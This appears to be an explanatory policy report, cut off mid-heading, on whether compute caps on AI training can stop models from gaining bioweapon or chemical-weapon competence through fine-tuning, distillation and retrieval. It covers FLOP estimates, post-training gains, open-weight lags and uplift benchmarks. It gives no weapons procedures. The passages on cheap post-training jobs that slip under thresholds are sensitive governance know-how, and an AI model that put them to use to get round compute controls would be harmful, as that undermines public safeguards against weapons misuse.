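# Can fine-tuning, distillation and retrieval give language models below a training-compute cap weapons-relevant competence?

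## Compute caps and what happens to a model after pretraining

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train one AI model. Several groups have drafted international agreements around such a cap. They mainly fear that developers will build systems nobody can control, but they also want to keep AI models from helping anyone make a biological or chemical weapon. A cap on training runs may not achieve the second aim, because a model's abilities can keep growing after its main run ends. Its owner, or anyone with a downloaded copy, can train it further on specialist texts, train it on the answers of a stronger model, or connect it to a search tool. If these methods can give a small model real competence with such weapons, a cap protects much less than it seems to.

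### Why proposals limit compute

Ideally a treaty would limit what a model can do, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would have preferred this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a global halt to the development of superhuman AI, and their November 2025 draft is the running example below. But nobody can predict with confidence, before training, what a new model will be able to do. Computing operations are easier to limit because a developer has to plan and pay for them, and they leave traces.

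*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists the practical advantages of compute thresholds. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it and knows the figure before releasing the model. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can potentially check the figure afterward without seeing proprietary information. Compute also rises with cost, so a rule based on it falls on the richest developers and mostly spares university laboratories.

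Compute caps matter because a model's ability has so far depended heavily on its training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article, sets out the evidence from scaling laws, the measured relation between training compute and a model's prediction error on text it has not seen. The error falls smoothly as compute rises, but practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. A regulator who knows a model's training compute therefore has a fair idea of its general ability but a much poorer idea of whether it has a particular skill, which is the concern with weapons.

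The relation between training compute and ability also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a training run at the cap would after two years match one that had originally needed nine times as much compute. They propose restricting research on algorithms as well as training. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had proposed a simpler remedy, in which the parties would meet at least once a year to review the cap, expecting to lower it.

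### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The six has a simple origin. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter after the prediction costs about twice as much again, so four more. A model with 7 billion parameters that reads 550 billion tokens therefore needs

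6 × (7 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) reports that its model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, activates 37 billion of them per token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

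The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. OpenAI states that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the chip's rated speed for 16-bit numbers, with no idle time, that comes to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Real training reaches perhaps 40 percent of the rated speed, which lowers the estimate to 3 × 10^24. If the training used 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, the estimate at 40 percent would be 6 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate about 5 × 10^24 for the model.

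These estimates are rough. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers an error of 30 percent. When the legal thresholds are ten or a hundred times apart, an error of that size matters only for a model very close to one of them.

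### Two cap levels and the models around them

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Post-training would have a separate, lower limit. The 7-billion-parameter example falls just inside the monitored range. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP.

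Miotti had also started from 10^24, so the figure has some support among people who want a strict cap. It is still a judgment, and Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They set the cap below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, to leave room for the algorithms to improve.

The EU's AI Act provides a second, looser level, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this could pose "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't ban models above this level, but 10^25 is the best-known threshold in force and shows what a more permissive cap might look like.

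| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap at 10^24 | Cap at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter example | 2.3 × 10^22 | under | under |
| gpt-oss-20b | roughly 5 × 10^23 | under | under |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10^24 | over | under |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | over | under |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 5 × 10^24 | over | under |
| Llama 3 405B | about 3.8 × 10^25 | over | over |

The figure for gpt-oss-20b follows from OpenAI's remark that it needed almost ten times fewer chip-hours than its larger sibling.

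DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b fall below a cap of 10^25 FLOP, so anyone could lawfully train similar models under it. Under a cap of 10^24, DeepSeek would have had to stop training V3 after about 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of the number it used. Evidence that models like these can gain some ability after pretraining therefore bears directly on a cap of 10^25, but only indirectly on a cap of 10^24.

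Neither level reaches backward. By mid-2025, on Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP.

### After pretraining

Developers train a language model in stages, and the first, pretraining, is usually by far the largest. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and in the process picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, or work through hard problems at length. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

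When European legislators wrote the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to a 2025 essay that the research group Epoch AI published with policy writers from Google DeepMind. DeepSeek spent 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours on post-training, or about 0.2 percent. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's main round of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B used about 1 percent of the pretraining compute. That is still 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, fifteen times the entire compute budget of the 7-billion-parameter example.

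Training after pretraining can improve a model far more than its small share of the compute would suggest. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the scores were 50 and 95 percent. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and Epoch AI judges that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing as further pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Reinforcement learning with about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute raised its score on a mathematics competition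 from 10 to 71 percent.

Both cases began with a strong pretrained model, which Epoch AI considers necessary. It is much less clear how strong that model has to be. Erben and colleagues describe a model with only 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning that used about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. They add that small models seem to lack the flexibility across subjects that larger ones have. A small model under a compute cap may therefore gain a narrow skill with little extra compute, but it is an open question whether helping with a weapon is a narrow skill.

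Three ways of adding ability after pretraining matter most here, and a cap on training compute touches each of them differently.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as the research papers of one field. It changes the weights, and its operations count as training compute, though there are usually few of them. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of specialist text would take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than one five-thousandth of the compute used in its pretraining.

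In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher, which may be finished answers or the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. This training changes the student's weights and counts toward the cap, but the compute used to train the teacher generally does not. The European Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude it. DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly by distillation, with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 as a teacher in post-training.

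Retrieval gives a model documents or a search tool while it is being used. It doesn't change the weights, so it adds nothing to training compute, however much it improves the answers. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, so their cap doesn't cover retrieval.

### Open weights

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps the weights on its own servers and can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or withdraw the service. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses the term for releases in which the developer makes the core parameters public. Anyone can download these parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. The weights are enough for fine-tuning, but the standard definition of open source also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The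 state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one.

Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could not stop people from using models whose weights are already public, including those far above the cap. It could at most prevent large modifications. Everyone would therefore still have access to models at least as good as the best open-weight models available when the agreement took effect.

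That floor is high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. It compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

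Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla finds 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test questions were public, but 8 to 10 months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate and Raschka's three months may be too short. Closed laboratories also hold unreleased models, which none of these comparisons can include.

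The lag also varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the cybersecurity lag at 6 to 7 months. None of these estimates isolates biology or chemistry. The lag could be longer there because some developers remove dangerous material before training. For example, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss.

These figures also don't describe models below the cap. Amazon Ergo activates 55 billion parameters per token, so by the rule of thumb it would have passed 10^24 FLOP after about 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of the number DeepSeek-V3 was trained on two years earlier. An open-weight model that stayed under the MIRI cap would presumably trail the best closed models by much more than three months.

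## Two views on whether a cap can hold weapons-relevant competence down

Weapons-relevant competence is the ability to give real help with making a biological or chemical weapon, which takes more than general knowledge of the science. Researchers disagree about whether a cap on training compute could keep language models from gaining it. Some argue that post-training can add so much ability to a model trained below the cap, with so little extra compute, that the cap hardly matters. Others argue that pretraining largely determines what a model can learn to do later, so a cap still limits competence. Both sides rely mostly on tests of mathematics, programming and general science, which are only indirect evidence about weapons.

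### The case that post-training defeats the cap

The argument runs as follows:

1. Much of a model's useful ability comes from what people do with it after pretraining.
2. Those steps cost too little for anyone to police.
3. Capable models are already public, and so is the scientific literature.
4. Therefore a limit on pretraining compute does not limit competence.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, supplied the main evidence for the first premise. They reviewed fourteen techniques for improving a model after it has been trained. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a general knowledge test may not be equally hard to achieve, so they compared the techniques by converting each gain into training compute, using a measure they call the compute-equivalent gain.

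To calculate it, they take a model trained with an amount of compute C and note its score after someone has applied the technique. They then estimate C′, the compute that a similar model would need to reach the same score without the technique. The gain is the ratio of the two:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that, on that test, the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

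Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters, is an example. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The original training took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and the fine-tuning about 10^19, less than a thousandth as much. Afterward the model beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3's training had taken about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly twenty times as much, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

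The table gives a selection of the results. The one-time cost is the compute for fine-tuning as a share of the original training compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on factual knowledge and mathematics, none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on scientific papers (Minerva) | over 67 on hard mathematics, about 5 on easier mathematics and general science | about 10% | unchanged |
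| Imitating a stronger teacher (Orca) | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| Training on human feedback (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some had gains above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. If such gains carried over to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a gain of 5 would make a model trained at the cap perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about what gpt-oss-120b used. A gain of 20 would make it perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

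Davidson and colleagues conclude that inspectors who look for large training runs would miss improvements that take little compute, so governments also need ways to regulate what happens after training. They advise developers to treat any measurement of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower bound and to leave a safety margin, because someone may later find a better technique.

### Limits of the measure

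The factors are less precise than they look. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running experiments, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their own method does well. A factor can also be large because extra training compute barely raises scores on a particular test. One calculation put Minerva's gain on a mathematics benchmark at a factor of 1,700, and at 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote among its own answers. Davidson and colleagues concede that some of these numbers seem implausibly high. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was smaller when they recalculated it with newer models.

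The factors don't simply multiply either, because techniques aimed at the same task tend to overlap. Two techniques with a factor of 10 each will probably give less than 100 together. Most techniques also help in only one area, whereas more pretraining tends to help in all areas, which matters if assisting with a weapon draws on many different skills.

Larger models often gain more from these techniques, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. This suggests that a low enough cap would make both pretraining and post-training less effective. But Toolformer and Orca were far below the cap, with base training of 1.5 × 10^22 and 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and they still gained enough to match GPT-3 or an early version of ChatGPT on some tests. The survey doesn't show that a model of that size can match the best models of 2026.

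### Reasoning models

Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind restated the argument in 2025, after developers had learned to train models to reason at length. Their main example is that o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, up from GPT-4o's 48 percent, with probably less than 10 percent more compute.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts that jump into a compute-equivalent gain. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to score across OpenAI's earlier models, and estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to score as well as o1. Other tests and pairs of models gave factors between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. A comparison of two Claude models suggests that only half of the gain comes from the training. The other half comes from longer reasoning, which can produce ten to twenty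 times as much text per question.

A tenfold gain across many subjects would undermine a cap more than a larger gain on one mathematics test. About 10 percent of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and most of the rest improved by more than five points. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, which provides a clear training signal. Advice about laboratory work is much harder to check automatically. Epoch AI expects the gains to spread to such subjects but cannot say how fast.

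According to the 2025 essay, the usual way of counting compute adds up pretraining and post-training FLOP as if all operations were worth the same, although reasoning training can add far more ability per operation. Epoch AI and its co-authors estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training stays this efficient at larger scales, a future model could remain far below a threshold and still have the abilities the threshold was meant to catch. The rules also generally leave out the compute that goes into reward models, the separate models that score a student's answers during reinforcement learning.

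All the scores in the essay come from general benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, and a model can answer more of them correctly without becoming better at guiding someone through a weapons project.

Epoch AI and its co-authors also don't want to abandon compute metrics, which still have practical advantages. They expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. They think compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny, even if it can't predict exactly what those models can do. This use is less demanding than holding competence down, because regulators who use compute to choose which models to test can learn more from the tests, whereas a cap meant to prevent weapons-relevant competence has to be low enough that no model beneath it has that competence.

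### Cheap methods and public models

The second premise, about policing, rests on how little fine-tuning costs compared with the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which few organisations could pay. They found that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01 percent of the original training, which for a model like GPT-4 would be under $5,000. This estimate excludes the labour of preparing data and testing the results, which can cost more than the compute. For example, checking the reasoning steps in one mathematics dataset took thousands of hours of human work.

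Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that abilities that appear in the best closed models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, less than a year later. It bases this on open-weight models small enough to run on a personal computer.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from MIRI, the institute that drafted the cap. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to reach successive levels of performance on a widely used index fell, based on the models that reached each level with less compute than any earlier model. The draft agreement used a threefold fall each year, a figure based on pretraining alone. With post-training included, MIRI finds that the required compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its overall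 estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP after about two years. If the compute needed fell twentyfold a year, it would take about nine months.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* illustrates the trend with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later. The newer model was trained with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of the older model's compute, so it falls under the MIRI cap. The base versions, before the main post-training, performed about equally well, but the finished version of the newer model, reasoning at length, was clearly better than its finished predecessor.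 A critic in the discussion below the article thought the method overstates the trend, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and newer models use more compute on each answer, but agreed that threefold a year is too low.

Supporters of a cap reasonably reply that catching up requires someone to be ahead. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* itself suggests that followers move fast partly because they can generate training data with a stronger model, and partly because a rival's success proves that a result is possible. Under a cap, nobody could lawfully train the stronger model. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. The measured trend comes from years in which neither restriction applied, so catch-up would probably be slower under an agreement that people obeyed. The trend is still a serious warning about any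 agreement that caps compute but does not restrict research.

### The case that the cap still binds

The opposing view starts from the claim that fine-tuning can improve a model considerably at narrow tasks but mostly just adjusts its general abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe this as generally accepted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They estimate that fine-tuning has to reach 14.4 percent of the original training compute before it raises performance by a statistically significant amount, and that the rise is then only about 2 percent.

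They cite two experiments that looked inside fine-tuned models. Prakash and colleagues studied how models keep track of the people and objects in a text, and found that fine-tuning strengthened mechanisms the models already had. Jain and colleagues used artificial tasks whose procedures they knew exactly, and found that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying abilities and typically added a small adjustment on top of them.

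*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) summarises similar evidence that pretrained models already have strong abilities, and that the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model choose nearly the same words, differing mainly in style. Its own experiments show that a training method with no human labels can match or beat human supervision on a variety of tasks. If humans don't have to supply the right answers, the model must already have had most of the knowledge.

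On this view, the amount of pretraining limits how competent a model below the cap can become. Post-training can bring the model up to that limit, but only more pretraining can raise the limit.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because it is behind the large gains in reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to test whether it lets a model solve new problems. The model attempts each problem many times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training raises the model's score on a single attempt but not its score over many attempts, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally but has not learned to solve new ones.

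Several research groups have found this pattern. A plausible reason is that the method rewards correct attempts, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. The same paper proposes a staged curriculum to get around this.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that a model can practise simple steps it already solves sometimes and then combine them into longer chains of reasoning that the original model never produced. The experiments behind the dispute mostly use mathematics and artificial puzzles. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. It cites work showing that base models can already backtrack and check their own answers, and that reasoning training mainly teaches them when to do so.

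Even if fine-tuning only brings out abilities a model already has, that is reassuring only about models that did not gain dangerous abilities in pretraining. Anyone with the weights of a public model trained with more compute than the cap allows could still use a small amount of fine-tuning to bring out any dangerous abilities it already has.

Reliability also matters to users. A model that gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who cannot recognise it. If training makes the same model right nine times in ten, it becomes far more helpful, whether or not researchers would call the ability new.

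Fine-tuning can teach a model facts it never encountered, but it has to supply those facts rather than bring them out. Researchers have begun to measure how much training this takes for models whose developers removed hazardous material before pretraining.

### Where dangerous abilities first appear

A cap would be more useful if new dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs, because a ban on those runs could then keep the abilities from appearing at all. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic and similar jumps in other models and on other tasks. Some researchers think the jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show steady progress. The article argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since what matters about a self-driving car, for example, is how often it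 crashes. The same reasoning applies to a long technical project if one serious mistake would ruin it.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* examines a related hypothesis, that the most important algorithmic advances pay off only with large amounts of compute. If so, a model below the cap would benefit less from algorithmic progress elsewhere. The hypothesis has clear exceptions, such as layer normalisation, a technique that makes training more stable. It sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it in large ones.

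GPT-5 is the obvious counterexample to "largest runs first". According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model for tasks such as programming and search. In Epoch AI's simplified illustration, spending $2 million on the new kind of post-training could cut the pretraining a developer needs from $200 million to $20 million.

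Epoch AI also thought the exception would be temporary. It argued that OpenAI chose a smaller model because reasoning training was new, hard to scale and subject to commercial deadlines, and it expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Both models were almost certainly far above 10^24 FLOP, so while the episode shows that the largest model need not be the best, it isn't evidence that a model below the cap can lead the field.

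If a cap did stop the most capable models from gaining new abilities, it would also stop those abilities from spreading. Developers could not release stronger open-weight models or use stronger teachers, because nobody would have trained any. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a weaker version of this point for thresholds that only trigger scrutiny: if the best-resourced developers reach an ability first, others have time to prepare defences before it becomes common. Both benefits apply only to future abilities, because a cap cannot undo what the best existing models can already do.

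### Existing models and large modifications

Scher and colleagues accept this limit, noting that many of the 50 to 100 models already above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 have public weights and that people could go on using them. Fewer models were above the looser threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos put the number at around 20 at the end of 2024. Both counts are now old, and developers have since released much stronger open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.

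The draft agreement therefore restricts how models can be modified. It would ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would see the code and the data. To make these limits enforceable, Scher and colleagues would require every group of more than sixteen H100 chips, or the equivalent, to be moved into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running continuously would need about ten weeks to reach 10^23 FLOP.

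The next table compares these limits with the compute for several post-training jobs. The figures for specialist text use the earlier rule of thumb, and the figure for R1-Zero is set at a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute.

| Post-training job | Compute (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, 100 million tokens of specialist text | 4 × 10^18 | no approval needed |
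| Toolformer, learning to use tools | 10^19 | no approval needed |
| DeepSeek-V3, 100 million tokens of specialist text | 2 × 10^19 | no approval needed |
| Orca, imitating a stronger teacher | 2 × 10^21 | no approval needed |
| Llama 3 405B, main round of fine-tuning | 3.5 × 10^23 | banned |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | about 7 × 10^23 | banned |

The limits would catch the kind of training that turned DeepSeek's base model into a strong reasoner. This supports the claim that an agreement can prevent large modifications, which seem to produce the broadest gains. But the limits would miss fine-tuning on one field's literature, which uses at least several hundred times less compute than they allow. Sixteen H100s could finish the first job in the table in about five minutes. MIRI chose the 10^22 level because models trained from scratch with that much compute have so far seemed harmless,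 but this doesn't show that applying the same compute to a strong existing model would be harmless.

MIRI's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which helps explain its reasoning. Scher and colleagues mention novel biological weapons as one of several further dangers that a halt would reduce. They don't claim that their cap would hold weapons-relevant competence at today's level. They warn that governments will have to control use as well as training if someone has already trained a model whose use alone could cause a catastrophe. They also say that a new method that makes much better use of fine-tuning, or of computing while a model answers, would pose a major risk to the agreement and might come with little warning.

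The second view therefore depends on timing. A cap can keep dangerous models from being built if governments adopt it before such models become public, but after that it mainly stops matters from getting worse.

### Where the two views part

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as competence. Post-training has repeatedly raised scores on difficult science questions with little compute, which strongly supports the first view if competence means answering such questions. But general benchmarks provide little evidence about whether a model can help someone through a long project in which they can't easily tell good advice from bad. A broad ability of that kind may depend more on pretraining than a single skill does.

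The two sides also make different predictions about fine-tuning. If it only brings out ability the model already has, a sub-cap model should improve quickly and then gain little from more specialist text. If it adds ability, the model should keep improving as it trains on more. Researchers don't yet have a standard way to separate the two effects. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions for doing so and calls the distinction essential for judging a model's capabilities and safety.

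Another disagreement concerns teacher models. Davidson and colleagues point out that distillation cannot improve the largest existing models, because it requires a better and larger teacher. A cap on new training would thus limit how good the best teacher can become, but it would not remove existing teachers. Anyone can keep using public weights, and a company with a closed model could continue to sell access to it. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on whether today's teachers are already capable enough to pass on dangerous competence, and on how much of it a small student can absorb.

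A cap on training matters less if retrieval can replace most of what a larger model has memorised, and more if the user mainly needs judgment about which documents to trust and how to apply them. Existing rules do little to address retrieval. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the current compute thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to the computing a model does when people use it, though it describes thresholds as useful for an early screening of models.

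The last disagreement is about whether anyone can count post-training compute at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, cheap fine-tuning and inference-time compute among the ways around a threshold, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's judgment that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Others have proposed rules that would count more of this compute, which could plausibly cover a run the size of R1-Zero's because it needs many chips for a long time. A job that takes sixteen chips five minutes is much harder to detect, so a cap would do least to limit weapons-relevant competence if such small jobs are enough to produce it.

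## How weapons-relevant competence is measured

A post-trained model below the compute cap would count as dangerous if people using it got substantially further with a weapons project than similar people without it. Researchers call this difference uplift. The people without the model would need access to everything else that is freely available, which now includes strong open-weight models as well as search engines and scientific papers. To show that post-training was responsible for the uplift, a tester would also have to run the comparison with the same model before the extra training.

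Nobody has settled how much uplift would be too much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double if a future laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. Their estimate is a judgment, but it suggests that risk need not rise in proportion to uplift.

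A direct test would require someone to build a weapon, so researchers use substitutes. The easiest to run are multiple-choice questions about related but harmless science. Expert-written tests of practical troubleshooting come closer to measuring what a user would need. The best evidence comes from controlled trials, in which some people work with a model and others work without one. Such trials take months, and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* points out that they don't fit companies' schedules for releasing models. Most of what researchers know about fine-tuned models therefore comes from multiple-choice questions.

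### Multiple-choice questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used proxy benchmark. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, consists of public four-option multiple-choice questions. Specialists wrote them to cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats, on six topics that include virology and bioterrorism. A model that guesses at random should score 25 percent.

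A model can do much better than chance without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. Language models can also work out some answers from the four options without seeing the question.

These flaws make a middling score very hard to interpret. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its score will be

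*k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*),

so a score of 50 percent means that it knows a third of the answers. If it instead picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know, and this works 46 percent of the time, the same score means that it knows only about 7 percent. The example matters because O'Brien and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter model only until it reached 50 percent on the public benchmark.

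They made two versions of the test to correct for the shortcuts. For the first, they dropped the questions that three other language models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they showed the model only the question and measured the probability it assigned to each candidate answer, adjusted for length. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make sense only when the whole list of options is visible, such as questions with "all of the above" as an option.

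The corrected versions better measure what a model remembers, but they still don't measure whether it can help anyone. O'Brien and colleagues say that real capability may also require skills such as interpreting images and using software tools.

### Practical troubleshooting

Laboratory work often fails, so expert-written tests compare how well models and specialists can work out why. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, where the model has to pick out every correct statement in a list. This makes guessing much less effective. With only four statements, a random guesser would get the whole list right about one time in sixteen.

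The best models outscore experts on these tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives similar results from private tests that also cover chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 44 percent on its biology troubleshooting questions and 38 percent on the chemistry ones, and the best models scored almost 90 percent higher in relative terms. By mid-2025, models were also beating experts at diagnosing problems from photographs, on questions the institute had designed to resemble those a beginner would ask.

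The writer of a good troubleshooting question has already noticed the problem, selected the relevant facts and described them in the right vocabulary. Newer tests remove some of this help. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. A one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it.

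LabBench is small, and its marking criteria follow what each laboratory decided, so a different but sensible choice could lose marks. OpenAI had a related worry about older benchmarks, that charts and images chosen for publication may be less ambiguous than the ones scientists see every day. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* therefore introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data.

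### Trials at a computer

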